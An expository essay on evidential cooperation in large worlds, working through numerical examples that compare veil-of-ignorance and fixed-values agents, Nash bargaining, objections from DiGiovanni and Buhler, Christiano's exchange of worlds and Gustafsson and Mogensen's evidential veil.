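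Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) is the proposal to benefit the values of distant agents because doing so is evidence that they will benefit ours. In one of Oesterheld's examples, someone cares only about reducing suffering and lives where little suffering is left. They can reduce it slightly further, which is worth 1 unit by their values, or create a happy society full of art and science, which is worth 100 units to agents elsewhere who value these things. One such agent, an art lover, lives in a world already full of interesting things and could relieve a great deal of suffering with little loss by their own values. The two will never meet, but if they think alike, each has a reason to help the other's cause. If the art lover's help is also worth 100 units to the first person, a d above 0.01 is enough to make creating the happy society the better choice for that person.

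This example has only two agents, but Chi and Aldred also work through a model with a million. Of these, 10,000 (counting you) have your values, and the other 990,000 have values that are neutral from your point of view, such as wanting more paperclips. Each agent can make either $1 worth of what it values or $3 worth spread evenly over what all million agents value. Your choice makes each other agent more likely to choose the same way, by 0.002 if it shares your values and by 0.001 if it doesn't. The table shows the expected money for your values that you can credit to each choice.

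| Source of the money | If you keep | If you cooperate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| You | $1.00 | $0.03 |
| Agents who share your values | $20.00 | $0.60 |
| Agents with other values | $0 | $29.70 |
| Total | about $21 | about $30 |

So you should cooperate, although Chi and Aldred invented these figures for illustration and warn that the result is sensitive to them.

The ratio between your influences on the two groups of agents matters much more than how little influence you have on each agent. If both influences were a hundred times smaller and both groups a hundred times larger, every total would stay the same. But if your influence on agents who share your values stays at 0.002, cooperating is better only if your influence on the others is above about 0.0007, roughly a third as much. The same condition applied in the gift case, where d had to be above a third because the only agent with A's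 values was A itself, and an agent's influence on its own choice is 1.

The model also includes an assumption about how common each value system is. Cooperators divide their $3 among value systems in proportion to how many agents hold each one. If you were the only agent with your values, cooperating would bring those values about a third of a cent, so you should take the dollar. With the other figures unchanged, cooperating is worthwhile only if at least about a thousand of the million agents share your values. If more than a third of all agents share them, more than $1 of your own $3 goes to your values, so you should cooperate even if you have no acausal influence.

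Chi and Aldred acknowledge that this creates a difficulty. Agents with very rare values will see that they should keep, so they are not really in the same situation as everyone else, and your cooperating is poor evidence that they will cooperate. The model still counts them as correlated with you.

### A compromise utility function

An agent that decides to cooperate must still choose whose values to promote and by how much. Oesterheld suggests a compromise utility function, a weighted sum of the utility functions of all superrational agents. They should all maximise the same sum, with weights that let everyone gain equally from the compromise. This looks just like the formula for choosing behind the veil, but the agent uses it for a different reason. It expects its own values to do better if everyone maximises the sum than if nobody does.

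*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) shows why everyone should use the same weights. Suppose one agent could make 1 more unit of B's good by making 1 less of A's, while a second agent could make 2 more units of A's good by making 1 less of B's. If both do so, the world has one more unit of A's good and no less of B's. Such opportunities remain as long as the agents trade off the goods at different rates, and they disappear when everyone maximises the same weighted sum. The outcome is then Pareto optimal, meaning nobody could do better without somebody else doing worse. In the gift case, the exchange rates are fixed at 3 to 1, so both agents give if they use any shared weight on A's values between 1/4 and 3/4.

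The proof assumes that an agent's utility is a sum of separate contributions from each part of the universe. This excludes, for example, someone who cares about the average happiness of all beings everywhere.

Oesterheld suggested getting the weights by rescaling the utility functions so that they all have the same variance. Treutlein objects that this can make someone worse off than having no deal. In a two-player example, player 1 can give up 1 unit of utility to bring player 2 a gain of 3. Player 2 has nothing to offer in return, because the action it likes best is already the best one for player 1. The two utility functions have the same variance, so under this rule player 1 must make the sacrifice and ends up with −1 instead of 0. Player 1 is meant to be acting on its own values, which give it no reason to take part, even if an impartial observer might approve.

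### ECL as a bargaining problem

Treutlein therefore recommends choosing the outcome first and working out the weights afterwards, as in bargaining. A bargaining problem consists of a disagreement point, which is what each player gets if they make no deal, and the combinations of payoffs the players could produce together. The Nash bargaining solution is the outcome that maximizes the product of the players' gains over the disagreement point.

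In the gift case, the natural disagreement point is for both agents to keep, which leaves each with 1 unit. If both give, each gains 2 units, and the product of their gains is 4, higher than for any other combination, even if the agents can split their units. Doubling the numbers on B's utility scale would double every product, so it would not change which combination has the highest. The agents therefore do not have to decide how many concerts are worth a garden, which was one of the hardest parts of choosing behind the veil.

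The solution also handles cases in which neither agent is better at making the other's good. Treutlein describes Alice, who has 10 units of resources, and Bob, who lives elsewhere and has 5. Alice's utility is the total amount they both spend on her good. Bob's has diminishing returns in each place separately, so x units spent on his good in one place are worth √(2x) to him. If each spends only on their own good, Alice gets 10 and Bob about 3.16. In the Nash solution, each spends 1.85 units on Bob's good and the rest on Alice's, so Alice gets 11.3 and Bob about 3.85. Bob gains because the first units Alice spends on his good add much more to his utility than the last units he spent on it himself.

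Agents that cannot talk also need to pick the same solution. Treutlein thinks the Nash solution could be a Schelling point, an option that people converge on because each expects the others to pick it. The Nash solution is the only one that satisfies a short list of plausible axioms, so someone who looks for reasonable axioms may expect similar agents elsewhere to find the same ones. Treutlein presents this as a judgment about psychology and does not prove it.

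Game theorists usually check whether an outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player could do better by changing only its own action. In the gift case, the only Nash equilibrium is for both agents to keep. For ECL, Treutlein uses a concept from *Dependency Equilibria* by Spohn (2007), who wanted to make sense of cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma played only once. In a dependency equilibrium, every action that a player might take is at least as good for it as the alternatives, given what each action indicates about the other players.

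Treutlein proves that any outcome that is at least as good for everyone as a Nash equilibrium is a dependency equilibrium. This includes both agents giving, but also both keeping and many unequal splits. The proof constructs beliefs under which anyone who departs from the cooperative outcome should expect the others to stop cooperating. It shows that such beliefs are coherent, but an agent would need some other reason to hold them.

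Treutlein also calculates how the gains from cooperation shrink as agents become less confident that others have different values. Suppose there are two value systems and a very large number of agents, each of whom assigns some probability to another agent having the other system. The table applies Treutlein's formulas to two kinds of diminishing returns, with a billion units of resources per agent in the logarithmic case. It shows each agent's gain as a percentage of what it would get without cooperation.

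| Probability that another agent has the other values | Utility grows with the square root of resources | Utility grows with the logarithm of resources |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1/2 | 41% | 93% |
| 1/4 | 5% | 30% |
| 1/10 | 0.6% | 9% |

The square-root gains fall so fast because the doubt reduces both the resources each agent devotes to the other's values and what it expects in return. Stuart Armstrong had earlier called this effect a "double decrease". With logarithmic returns, a good part of the gain survives because the first few resources that go to a value system are so useful.

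In this model, doubting that agents with other values reason as you do has the same effect as thinking there are fewer of them. Someone who believes the universe is full of such agents, but that few of them decide in a similar way, should use one of the lower rows.

When many agents bargain, some may prefer a deal with fewer members. In one of Treutlein's examples, three agents get 3 each without cooperation. The Nash solution gives the first two 4.33 each and the third 5.67. But the third can do little for the others, and the first two could get 5 each by cooperating only with each other. Each agent then has to guess which group its counterparts will join. Treutlein also constructs a case in which, under any agreement that leaves all three at least as well off as no deal, some of them could do better by cooperating only with each other. This counts against using "everyone keeps" as the disagreement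 point, although it is the obvious choice.

### Whom to benefit

The agent who helps you can be different from the one you help. Chi and Aldred illustrate this with three agents, whom we'll call Alice, Bob and Carol. Alice can keep $1 or give Bob $4. Bob can keep $1 or give Carol $5. Carol can keep $2 or give Alice $7. No two of them can help each other, but if they all see their decision as a choice between keeping and giving, Alice's giving is evidence that Carol will give.

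By the rule that d must be above c/b, giving is worthwhile for Alice if d is above 1/7, for Bob if it is above 1/4, and for Carol only if it is above 2/5. So Alice also needs to check the others' thresholds. If d seems to be 0.3, Alice would want Carol to give, but Carol would expect to lose by giving. If Carol can work this out, Alice's giving is not good evidence that Carol will give.

Influence can also be unequal. Finnveden describes another trio in which Alice thinks that she influences Bob, Bob thinks that he influences Carol, and Carol thinks that she influences Alice. In each case d is 0.5, and it is zero in the opposite direction. This might happen if each had already seen evidence of what one neighbour chose, since you have little influence over a choice you already know. Each of them can pay $1 to send $3 to either of the others.

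Alice should send money to Carol, who thinks she can influence Alice, rather than to Bob, whom Alice can influence. Sending it to Carol is evidence that Bob will also send money to the person who thinks she can influence him, which is Alice, so Alice expects to gain 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50. Sending it to Bob would be evidence that Bob will send money to Carol, which is worth nothing to Alice. Finnveden concludes that agents should benefit those who think they can influence them, provided that the chain of influence eventually loops back or goes on forever.

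An agent can also improve on its first guess about d. If A and B can each find out with little effort whether d is 0.5 or 0.1, Finnveden shows that they should, and then give only if it is 0.5. However, when A estimates how much B can influence it, A has to leave its own decision out of the evidence. Once A treats its choice as known, nothing B does can make that choice more or less likely, so B appears to have no influence and the reason for trading disappears.

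### Doubts about the correlations

Thinking about acausal influence may reduce how much of it an agent can use. Suppose A and millions of other agents have always been generous out of kindness. If A starts giving because of an argument about d instead, its choice is evidence mainly about agents who have considered a similar argument. Chi and Aldred accept that an agent can probably use only a small fraction of its total influence. In their model, this does little harm by itself, as long as the remaining agents are numerous and enough of them have other values.

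The objection in DiGiovanni's *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding* (2025) would be more serious, because it concerns the ratio between the two influences. DiGiovanni sketches a model of decision-making in which agents are plausibly much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who don't. In the million-agent model, lowering the influence on agents with other values from 0.001 to 0.0005 reduces the return from cooperating to about $15.50, while keeping still brings $21.

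One might hope that agents with other values are so numerous that weak correlations with them would be enough, as they were in Hofstadter's game. To test this, suppose that K agents share A's values, M agents share B's, and each can give up 1 unit of its own good to make 3 units of the other side's. Any agent's influence is r on those who share its values and s on those who don't. If the groups are large, giving costs A's values K × r and brings them 3 × M × s, so a large M is good for A. But for an agent on B's side, the cost is M × r and the return is 3 × K × s, so a large M makes the deal worse. Both sides gain only if s/r is above both K/3M and M/3K. At least one of these is always 1/3 or more, so no choice of group sizes helps if s is less than a third of r. (Numbers helped in Hofstadter's game because a single C benefited all the other players at once.)

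With larger gains from trade, s could be smaller relative to r. If each agent could make 100 units of the other side's good, instead of the 3 in the example of the suffering reducer and the art lover, s would only have to be above a hundredth of r. So DiGiovanni's objection is decisive only if the correlations are too weak for the gains to compensate, and both are hard to quantify.

Jim Buhler, in a post written in June 2023 and published later, accepts ECL in theory but doubts that it should change anyone's priorities in practice. He argues that ECL matters to a person only if three things are true. First, some of the agents whose decisions are tied to the person's must have different values. Second, the person must be able to find out what those values are and how common each one is. Third, the person must know of something they could do that would promote the resulting compromise better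 than pursuing their own values would. Buhler has since come to disagree with parts of the post, and considers DiGiovanni's version of the case better.

Buhler argues mainly against the second condition. If two agents' decisions are correlated, the most likely explanation is a common origin, such as similar genes, experiences or design. A common origin also tends to produce similar values. So the agents you are correlated with are not a representative sample of the universe's superrational agents, and you cannot infer what they want from what such agents generally want.

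Buhler illustrates the first premise with Alice, who plays a one-shot prisoner's dilemma after lunch. Most people would say her choice is more likely to match that of Alice before lunch than that of a random superrational agent from elsewhere in the universe with whom she shares no origin. Buhler thinks that even the match with her earlier self is fragile. For their choices to match, two agents need compatible decision theories, similar ways of forming beliefs and similar evidence, and a change of mood could make Alice reason differently about whether to cooperate.

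The lunch example makes it plausible that we are most strongly correlated with agents very similar to us. It does not show how much weaker the other correlations are, and the arithmetic depends on that. If moods easily break correlations, they also weaken the correlations between near-copies, which would lower r as well as s.

Chi and Aldred have a different view of what two agents need to have in common. They suggest that an agent can see itself as facing one abstract decision, whether to commit to cooperating with other agents who do ECL. Agents in very different circumstances could face this decision and might reason about it in similar ways, either because there is one correct way to reason or because successful agents tend to reason in ways that work. Chi and Aldred say that this argument is contested. Even if it succeeds, it shows only that the agents are more likely to all try to help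 each other, and doesn't answer Buhler's question about whose values to help.

An agent could avoid part of that question by looking for things that many value systems share. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* argues that ECL gives you a strong reason to shift money from goods that only you value to goods that all correlated agents value. Suppose there are 100 groups of equal size with different values, and $1 spent on some shared good is worth only 10 cents by each group's values. An agent that switches $1 from its own good to the shared one loses 90 cents by its own values, plus another 90 cents for each member of its group that switches too. But it gains 10 cents for each agent in the other 99 groups that switches. If the groups are large, switching is worthwhile when the agent's influence on agents in other groups is more than 1/11 of its influence on agents in its own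 group. This is much easier to satisfy than a threshold of 1/3. The agent would still have to guess what all the groups value, but it would not need to know in as much detail how common each group is.

### Which inputs are guesses

The gift case specifies the payoffs and leaves only d to be estimated. Someone using the procedure in a real case would have to estimate nearly everything. Cosmology gives some evidence that many other agents exist, but much less about how common each value system is among them. The size of the gains from trade would have to be guessed from ordinary economics, where diminishing returns are common. The disagreement point depends on what distant agents would do if they had never thought of ECL, which nobody can observe.

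The correlation strength, d, is the hardest quantity to estimate, partly for conceptual reasons. The procedure has an agent estimate d and then choose, but Treutlein doubts that these steps can be fully separated. A is trying to work out what B would do if A gave, and B is trying to work out the same about A. What A should infer about B may depend on what A commits to doing in response, so A has to make some of its choices while still estimating d.

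In *How ECL changes the value of interventions that broadly benefit distant civilizations*, Finnveden tentatively estimates that ECL makes such interventions perhaps 1.5 to 10 times as important. Buhler would assume that ECL makes no practical difference unless there were strong evidence that it does. Buhler warns that an agent that helps distant strangers based on a bad estimate is more likely to be a "sucker" than to gain from trade.

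## Running both procedures on the same cases

In the gift case, an agent that chooses from behind the veil and an agent that keeps its own values can both give. We can see how much this depends on the details by applying the same procedures to different cases. A veil agent follows the steps for choosing behind the veil, with equal weights unless stated otherwise and no aversion to risk. A fixed-values agent keeps its own values and gives only if its choice is good enough evidence of a return.

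### Where they agree

Suppose that A and B both exist, each has one unit of resources, the correlation strength d is 1, and a unit of A's good counts for as much as a unit of B's. As before, both kinds of agent give. The veil agent adds 1.5 to its weighted total by giving, instead of the 0.5 it would add by keeping its unit. The fixed-values agent loses 1 unit and gains 3. Whichever procedure the two agents share, each ends up with 3 units.

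Each of these conditions serves one of the two procedures. B has to exist because a fixed-values agent can expect a return only from an agent that exists, whereas a veil agent could put B's values on its list even if B didn't exist. Only the fixed-values agent uses d, and only the veil agent uses the common scale. Equal resources matter because they make "everyone gives everything" help both sides.

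The conditions are stricter than they need to be. Both agents give whenever d is above 1/3 and the weight on A's values is below 3/4. Both keep if d is below 1/3 and the weight is above 3/4, or if each unit given produces only 0.8 units of the other's good. But d estimates how B's choice correlates with A's, while the weight doesn't measure anything about B's choices, so nothing in the case makes d and the weight cross their thresholds together.

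### Weak correlation

At d = 0.2, a fixed-values agent expects giving to change its total by −1 + 3 × 0.2 = −0.4, so it keeps. The veil agent never used d, so it still gives.

Two veil agents would then get 3 units each, and two fixed-values agents would get 1 each. Even by A's own values, it is better for both agents to use the veil than for neither to. But switching to the veil is itself a choice, and whether A should make it depends on how much it raises the probability that B switches too. If the increase is only 0.2, the calculation is the same as before and A expects to lose 0.4 units. Treutlein proves more generally that if the players' actions are entirely independent, even superrational players are left with ordinary Nash equilibria, which here means that both keep.

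The veil agent's reliability also lets a fixed-values agent take advantage of it. Suppose a fixed-values A knows that B is a veil agent. B will give no matter what A does, so A's choice is no evidence about B's, and d is 0. A keeps and gets 4 units, and B gets none. A would cooperate if B's giving depended on the same reasoning as its own.

### When B cannot or will not reciprocate

Suppose that B has no resources. If A gives, there will be 3 units of B's good and none of A's. If A keeps, there will be 1 unit of A's good and none of B's. The veil agent gives, since 1.5 is still more than 0.5. The fixed-values agent keeps, because B can't send anything in return, however similar its reasoning is to A's. Adding more agents doesn't help B much, because agents who help each other in a circle, as Alice, Bob and Carol did, each need something to give, and B has nothing.

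The result can depend on why B has nothing, though. Suppose there was only one unit at first, and a fair coin gave it to A. Consider a version of A that is updateless about facts but scores everything by its own values. Before the toss, keeping was worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 to A. With a policy of giving, A would lose that 0.5, but if B had the same policy, A would get 3 units whenever B won the toss, which is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. So A should give if 1.5 × d is more than 0.5, which again means d is above 1/3.

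This version of A helps a powerless B without giving B's utility function any weight. So an agent that helps those who can't repay it may only be judging its policy from before it knew who would be powerless, without being updateless about its values. If every prior A would use gives agents like B no chance of getting resources, only the veil agent helps.

B could also have a unit but be unwilling to give it, say because B is a causal reasoner and keeps it whatever happens. If A is a veil agent, it gives anyway, which leaves 0 units of A's good and 4 of B's. If A has fixed values, it keeps its unit. Treutlein models this by dividing agents into cooperators and everyone else, and assuming that the two groups act independently. The others' actions then add the same amount to a cooperator's expected utility whether or not it cooperates, so they don't affect its choice. Treutlein doesn't consider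 the independence entirely realistic, because a cooperator might think that the others are more likely to be uncooperative if it cooperates. In that case d would be negative, and at d = −0.1, A would lose 1.3 units by giving, instead of 1.

A causal reasoner, B, can still benefit from deals between other agents. If some agents who share B's values do cooperate, A has a reason to produce the good they value. B cares about that good wherever it exists, so it gains from a bargain it took no part in.

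### A different common scale

The veil agent can be less generous than the fixed-values agent, though it hasn't been in the cases so far. Suppose both agents accept a scale on which a unit of B's good counts a quarter as much as a unit of A's. With equal weights, A adds 0.5 to the total by keeping and 0.5 × 3 × 0.25 = 0.375 by giving, so it keeps. B adds 0.125 by keeping and 1.5 by giving, so it gives. Together they produce 4 units of A's good and none of B's.

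Two fixed-values agents with a high enough d would ignore the scale, because neither compares the two goods. Each would give up 1 unit of the good it wants to get 3 more. In this case A is more generous if it is selfish than if it is impartial, so B would do better with a selfish partner.

### Opposed values

In the gift case, A doesn't mind how much of B's good there is. Suppose instead that A wants as much music as possible, B wants as little as possible, and each unit of music is as good for A as it is bad for B. A can either add 1 unit of music or help B by removing 3. B can either remove 1 unit or help A by adding 3.

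With equal weights, each unit of music adds a half to the veil agent's total and subtracts a half, so the total is always zero. The agent is indifferent between making music, removing it and throwing its resources away. A small change in the weights ends this indifference. A makes music if its values have a weight of 0.51, but at 0.49 it devotes all its resources to removing music, even though music is the only thing it wants.

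With fixed values, A would lose 4 units by changing sides, since it would go from adding 1 to removing 3. If B also changed sides, A would gain those 4 units back. The expected result is −4 + 4d, which is zero if d is 1 and negative otherwise. So A works for its own side, and B does the same. No deal could help both of them, because whatever one gains the other loses.

They do not have to keep cancelling each other out, though. Oesterheld's work on superrationality gives a practical example, which Treutlein repeats, that if you campaign for your own moral values, this is evidence that others are campaigning for theirs, and the efforts may neutralise each other. Suppose A and B could each spend their unit on a garden that both value at 0.5. A veil agent makes the garden, because a garden adds 0.5 to the total and the fight over music adds nothing. A fixed-values A loses 0.5 by switching its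 own unit from music to a garden, but B's switch would give it 1.5, which is 1 for the music B no longer removes plus 0.5 for B's garden. A therefore switches if d is above 1/3, so a small shared interest can be enough for both procedures to choose the same action.

### Unequal resources

This case again uses the original goods, with d equal to 1, but A has 10 units of resources and B has 1. Without a deal, there will be 10 units of A's good and 1 of B's.

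The veil agent reasons about each unit as before, because the total doesn't depend on who owns the resources. Both agents give everything, which makes 3 units of A's good and 30 of B's. A ends up with 7 fewer units than if neither agent had cooperated.

Two fixed-values agents would look for terms that help both. Let a be the share of its resources that A gives, and suppose B gives its whole unit. The amounts are then

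A's good = 10 × (1 − a) + 3 = 13 − 10a

B's good = 10a × 3 = 30a

A is better off than without a deal if 13 − 10a is above 10, so a must be below 3/10. B is better off if 30a is above 1, so a must be above 1/30. The Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of the two gains:

(3 − 10a) × (30a − 1) = −300a² + 100a − 3

The slope of this expression is 100 − 600a, which is zero at a = 1/6. So A gives about 1.67 units and keeps the rest. A's good comes to about 11.3 units and B's to 5. (B should indeed give its whole unit. If both agents scaled down their gifts by the same proportion, both would gain less.)

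| Share A gives, if B gives everything | A's good | B's good |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1/30 | 12.7 | 1 |
| 1/10 | 12 | 3 |
| 1/6 (Nash solution) | 11.3 | 5 |
| 3/10 | 10 | 9 |
| All of it (equal-weight veil) | 3 | 30 |

These terms depend on perfect correlation. With a lower d, A loses 10a by giving and expects to gain 3d, while B loses 1 and expects to gain 30a × d. A deal has to satisfy both, so a must lie between 1/(30d) and 3d/10. At d = 0.5, the range is 1/15 to 3/20, which excludes the 1/6 they would have agreed on at d = 1. The range shrinks to a single point, a = 1/10, when d falls to 1/3. There, each agent gives 1 unit and neither expects a net gain. A's extra wealth doesn't change how strong the correlation has to be, but it does mean A keeps most of what it has.

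A fixed-values agent might give everything here if it were updateless about facts and a fair coin had decided who got the 10 units. Before the toss, A could expect 5.5 units of its good if both agents kept, and 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 30 = 16.5 if both gave everything. So it would choose the same policy as the veil agent, without weighing B's values. Treutlein holds that everyone in a compromise must expect to gain from it, including updateless agents, since they have some prior beliefs by which to judge a deal. If A is updateless, it must expect to gain before the toss rather than after it, but still by its own values. An agent that finds no such coin toss in its past has no reason of this kind to go beyond 3/10.

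The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is another candidate for fair terms. It gives each agent the same fraction of the largest gain that agent could have, which is 3 units for A and 30 for B. Under this solution, A gives about 24% of its resources, which results in 10.6 units of A's good and 7.2 of B's, and each agent gets about a fifth of its largest gain. Treutlein still considers the Nash solution the likelier Schelling point, partly because more models of actual bargaining support it. Google Scholar searches also found more than ten times as many papers on it, though Treutlein acknowledges that Nash's fame may partly explain the difference. Paper counts are also rather weak evidence of how aliens would bargain. If A guesses wrong about the terms, it may give more than it needed to or fail to match what B expects.

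### Numbers of agents and diminishing returns

Whether to count agents or value systems also affects both procedures, but not equally. Take the earlier group of five, in which four agents share A's values and one shares B's. Suppose each has one unit of resources and all are perfectly correlated. Without a deal, they produce 4 units of A's good and 1 of B's. If veil agents weight the two value systems equally, everyone gives, which produces 3 units of A's good and 12 of B's and leaves A's side worse off than without the veil. If they weight the five agents equally, the four with A's values keep their resources and the fifth gives, which produces 7 units of A's good and none of B's, so B's side is worse off.

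In a bargain between the two value systems, A's side would give 5/12 of its resources, producing 5.3 units of A's good and 5 of B's. If all five agents count as separate parties, the gain to A's values appears four times in the Nash product, so A's side gives about 22%, producing 6.1 units of A's good and 2.6 of B's. Treutlein prefers the Nash solution partly because it takes account of how many players share the same values. When two players with the same values divide a surplus with a third, they get two-thirds of it under the Nash solution but half under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. The amount A's side gives in the bargain depends on how the parties are counted, whereas the veil agents on A's side switch between giving everything and giving nothing.

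In these cases the veil procedure tends to take from whichever side has more, but only because of the exchange rates. In Treutlein's example of Alice and Bob, where Bob has half of Alice's resources and diminishing returns, both gained from the Nash solution. Suppose instead that they are veil agents who count a unit of Alice's utility as equal to a unit of Bob's. Spending x units on Bob's good in one place adds √(2x) to his utility and takes x from hers. The sum is highest at x = 0.5, so each of them spends half a unit on Bob's good and the rest on Alice's. Alice gets 14 and Bob gets 2, compared with 10 and about 3.16 without a deal. The veil procedure here takes from the poorer agent and gives to the richer one, because beyond the first half unit in each place, resources add more to her utility than to his.

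Each pair of numbers in the table below gives the result for A's values, then for B's. Both agents follow the procedure, except in the case where B reasons causally and only A follows it. The correlation strength is 1 unless the table gives another figure.

| Case | What A does as a veil agent | Result | What A does with fixed values | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original gift case | Gives | 3, 3 | Gives | 3, 3 |
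| d = 0.2 | Gives | 3, 3 | Keeps | 1, 1 |
| B has no resources | Gives | 0, 3 | Keeps | 1, 0 |
| B reasons causally (d = 0) | Gives | 0, 4 | Keeps | 1, 1 |
| B's good counts for a quarter as much | Keeps | 4, 0 | Gives | 3, 3 |
| Opposed values, d just below 1 | Indifferent | Undetermined | Works for its own side | 0, 0 |
| A has 10 units, B has 1 | Gives everything | 3, 30 | Gives 1/6 | 11.3, 5 |
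| Four agents to one, counting value systems | Gives everything | 3, 12 | Gives 5/12 | 5.3, 5 |
| Four agents to one, counting agents | Keeps | 7, 0 | Gives about 22% | 6.1, 2.6 |
| Alice (as A) and Bob (as B) | Spends 0.5 on Bob's good | 14, 2 | Spends 1.85 on Bob's good | 11.3, 3.85 |

Nobody in the fixed-values column does worse than they would have done with no deal, because the procedure requires this. Under the veil, one side does worse in seven of the ten cases, but the agents often produce much more in total. When A has 10 units, veil agents make 33 units of the two goods and bargainers make about 16.

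### Exchanging worlds

Christiano's exchange of worlds is a gift case in which each civilisation gives away its planet and its future. A civilisation about to build a dangerous AI would instead simulate the evolution of life until a new civilisation appeared. When the simulated civilisation was slightly less mature than its simulators, the simulators would show it the real world and hand over control. If every civilisation did this, each would lose its own world and receive another civilisation's. Christiano called the plan implausible and "completely insane".

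Suppose that in this case controlling a world is worth 1 to a civilisation, and worlds controlled by others are worth nothing to it. Building its own AI carries a 10% chance of extinction and otherwise leaves it in control, so this option is worth 0.9. A veil agent that weights all civilisations equally hands over its world, because that replaces an expected 0.9 with 1. A fixed-values civilisation gives up 0.9 in the hope of getting 1, so it should hand over only if d is above 0.9, compared with 1/3 in the gift case. Civilisations that evolved on different planets would have to be remarkably similar for d to reach 0.9.

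Christiano saw that not everyone would take part. Suppose half of civilisations are willing to hand over their worlds, and they do so to whoever appears in their simulations. A willing civilisation then gets half a world on average, while an unwilling one gets that half plus the 0.9 it kept, or 1.4 in total. So Christiano proposed that the simulators test whether the simulated civilisation would itself hand over control, and give it their world only if it would. The willing then exchange worlds among themselves and get 1 each, while the unwilling get only the 0.9 they kept.

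With screening, a civilisation no longer has to rely on others happening to think as it does. The other civilisations examine what it would do and treat it accordingly, much as Omega does, so a high d comes from prediction instead of resemblance. The predictions would have to be accurate. If half of civilisations are willing and the test misjudges 5% of each kind, the willing get 0.95 and the unwilling get the same amount, 0.9 plus 0.05.

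A veil agent has much less reason to screen than a fixed-values agent, for whom screening makes the exchange worth joining. A world controlled by an unwilling civilisation adds as much to the veil agent's total as one controlled by a willing civilisation, and Christiano acknowledged that some moral perspectives would accept such a transfer. Screening also requires more simulations, about ten times as many if only a tenth of civilisations would pass the test. The veil agent should therefore screen only if doing so persuades enough other civilisations to hand over their worlds.

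One reader pointed out a difficulty with the test under Christiano's post. A civilisation that would hand over its world might hand it to anyone, so the simulators need one that would also screen its successors, and whose successors would screen theirs. They can't check this by simulating everything, since a simulated civilisation has less computing power than they have and would need to run simulations of its own. Christiano thought they could instead predict whether a civilisation would try to carry out the scheme, for example by showing it faked results. The reader was less confident that we could predict the behaviour of alien societies.

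Christiano found the case for generosity most compelling if the simulated civilisation came from exactly the same distribution over possible civilisations as ours. The two procedures need this assumption for different reasons. Behind the veil, it supports equal weights, since we were as likely to be them as they were to be us. A fixed-values civilisation needs it to estimate its return. With a 10% risk of extinction, the exchange is a bad deal if we get back less than 0.9 of a world for each one we give, so a mismatch of more than about a tenth is too much. If simulations elsewhere produce civilisations with our values only half as often as evolution does, we get back only half a world. Christiano's intuition was that details such as planets being 10% smaller would not make a big moral difference, but he thought the decision-theoretic argument was more sensitive to details than the common-sense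 one.

The common-sense argument, the golden rule, does not require anything in return. Christiano wanted to relieve the suffering even of people in abject poverty and animals in factory farms, who have little to offer, because he would want the same if the positions were reversed. This is the case in which B has no resources, so a civilisation moved by the golden rule should be willing to help some of the civilisations that Christiano's test would reject.

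A causal reasoner could also join the exchange without a veil or acausal influence. It may not know whether it is outside, deciding whether to release someone, or inside, where its willingness to release others could cause its own release. If it gets 1 by being released and nothing by being left inside, it should be willing when its probability of being inside is above about 47%, because the chance of gaining 1 then outweighs the chance of losing 0.9 by releasing someone else.

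### A veil with evidential reasoning behind it

An agent can use both the veil and evidential reasoning, as people do in Gustafsson and Mogensen's *Future generations and the evidential veil of ignorance* (2025). The paper starts from Ideal Contractualism, the view that principles of justice are the ones that rational, self-interested people would choose behind a veil of ignorance. Future generations pose a problem for this view because the principles that people choose affect who will exist.

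Suppose the first generation can either consume everything and have no descendants, or save and create a second generation that will be much richer. The parties behind the veil don't know which generation they belong to. But if they think their choice causes the result, they can work this out despite the veil. The second generation will exist only if they choose to save. They themselves exist whatever they choose, so they must be the first generation. Each of them then does best by saving nothing.

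Gustafsson and Mogensen propose that the parties see their agreement as evidence of which principles govern society, not as the cause. The parties follow evidential decision theory, so they choose the principle that would be the best news. If they choose to save, they learn that a second generation probably exists and that they might be in it. They can infer that they are the first generation only if they choose not to save, and they may well prefer the news that they could be among the rich.

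The same change also gives the parties a reason to save for later generations. Suppose the parties know that they all belong to the same generation, but not which one. Earlier generations have either saved for them or not, and nothing the parties do can change that, so a causal reasoner would save nothing. But in Ideal Contractualism, the parties assume full compliance: people at all times follow the principles the parties choose. Choosing to save is therefore evidence that earlier generations saved too.

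Full compliance has the same effect as d = 1 in the gift case. Suppose every generation except the last can give up 1 unit to provide the next with 3. A party that could be in any generation is as likely to be one that gives as one that receives. Saving is worthwhile if 3d is above 1, so the threshold for d is again 1/3, and full compliance puts d well above it.

The argument for saving requires both ignorance and evidential reasoning. Gustafsson and Mogensen note that causal reasoners who believed their agreement caused nothing would have no preference between principles, even behind the veil. And if evidential reasoners knew that they were the first generation, no earlier generation could have saved for them, so choosing to save would bring them no good news. Ignorance and evidential reasoning are therefore distinct, since adding one to the other changes what the parties choose.

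This separates the two ideas, although the veil here hides the parties' place in history more than their values. The parties all want a high standard of living for themselves, so nobody has to decide how many concerts are worth a garden. They still have to decide how likely they are to be in each generation, and evidential decision theory doesn't determine these probabilities. In another of Gustafsson and Mogensen's cases, the first generation gets 5 if it doesn't save. If it saves, it gets 1, and there is a 50% chance that a second generation of the same size will exist and get 13.

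| How a party assigns the probabilities | Expected well-being from saving |
| --- | --- |
| Each generation is equally likely, even if it might not exist | (1 + 13) / 2 = 7 |
| Each possible position is equally likely | (1 + 13 + 1) / 3 = 5 |
| Each outcome of the chance event is equally likely, then each generation that exists in it | 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × 1 = 4 |

Saving is better than not saving on the first method, equally good on the second and worse on the third. Gustafsson and Mogensen choose the third, which amounts to maximising the expected average well-being of those who exist. They reject the others because, over a series of choices, each can lead the parties to a plan that is worse for everyone however chance turns out. In one example, only one generation exists, and the first method gives it a well-being of 2 or 10, depending on chance, when another plan would have given it 3 or 11.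 Under all three methods, the parties choose the option that would be the best news, so their evidential reasoning does not settle whether they should save.

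## Agents with other values who could have existed but do not

In the cases so far, B existed even when it had nothing to give. Suppose instead that a fair coin decides which of the two agents will ever exist, A on heads or B on tails. Whichever agent exists gets one unit of resources and, as before, chooses between 1 unit of its own good and 3 units of the other's. When A finds that it exists, it knows that the coin landed heads, so B does not exist and never will.

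| Agent | What giving is worth to it, compared with keeping | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Updating, with its own values | −1 | Keeps |
| Updateless about the coin, with its own values | 1/2 × 3d − 1/2 × 1 | Gives if d is above 1/3 |
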